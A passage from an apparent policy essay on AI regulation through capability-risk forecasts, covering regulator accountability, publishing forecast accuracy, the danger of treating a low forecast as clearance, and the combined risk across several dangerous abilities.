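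The regulator should answer for avoidable mistakes, such as wrong data, arithmetic errors, missed deadlines, concealed conflicts of interest and evidence it received but did not read. A developer harmed by such a mistake should get a prompt correction and, if it spent money as a result, some compensation. The regulator should then check whether the mistake affected anyone else, as the Fed did after Morgan Stanley's request.

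American law already makes a similar distinction. People generally can't sue the federal government for damages over decisions that involve policy judgement. But the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that this protection doesn't apply when officials break a mandatory rule. In that case, a child had caught polio from a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required safety data. If a law required the forecaster to inspect every trial run before issuing a probability, someone harmed by Model B might be able to sue over the forecaster's failure to do so. A suit based only on the 14% forecast having been too low would be much less likely to be allowed.

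Each year the regulator should publish the accuracy score of every forecast it has made, next to the developers' scores for the same models. An outside reviewer could then recommend giving more weight to whichever side had been more accurate. If a developer's forecasts were clearly better over ten or fifteen runs, the case for letting the regulator's forecast govern would be weak, even at the provisional stage.

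### A low forecast is not clearance

Suppose the panel accepts the developer's 14%, and the extra duties lapse. Model B still has about a one-in-seven chance of crossing the threshold. The expected loss is still 14 units, and there are fewer precautions against it. The company could truthfully tell customers that the government had found its model below the trigger. Insurers might lower their prices, the security team might lose its budget, and lawyers might use the forecast as a defence after an accident.

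Stress tests carry a similar danger, which is part of what Barr meant by illusory comfort. 鲍 reports that after every large bank passed in 2026, the banks paid shareholders a record amount. The payments may have been prudent, since the banks' projected capital ratios were far above the minimum, but they show how readily companies treat an official estimate as permission.

A forecast also covers only the ability it names. Suppose the regulator assessed Model B for five dangerous abilities and gave each a 14% chance of crossing its threshold. If the five were independent, the chance that the model would cross at least one threshold would be

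1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

The abilities probably rise together, which would lower the combined probability, but it would still be above 14% unless they were perfectly correlated. Model B could therefore be below the trigger in five separate notices and still be more likely than not to be dangerous in some way. The regulator should publish the combined probability with the separate ones, and the government may need a trigger for it too.

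The law can prevent some of the misuse by stating that a forecast below the trigger is no defence in court and does not remove any basic duty to test, monitor and protect a model. The regulator can also word its notice so that it is harder to use in advertising. For example, the notice could say "The forecast for this ability did not trigger extra duties, and about one in seven such models would cross the threshold" instead of "approved". The notice should carry an expiry date and lapse early if the plan changes.
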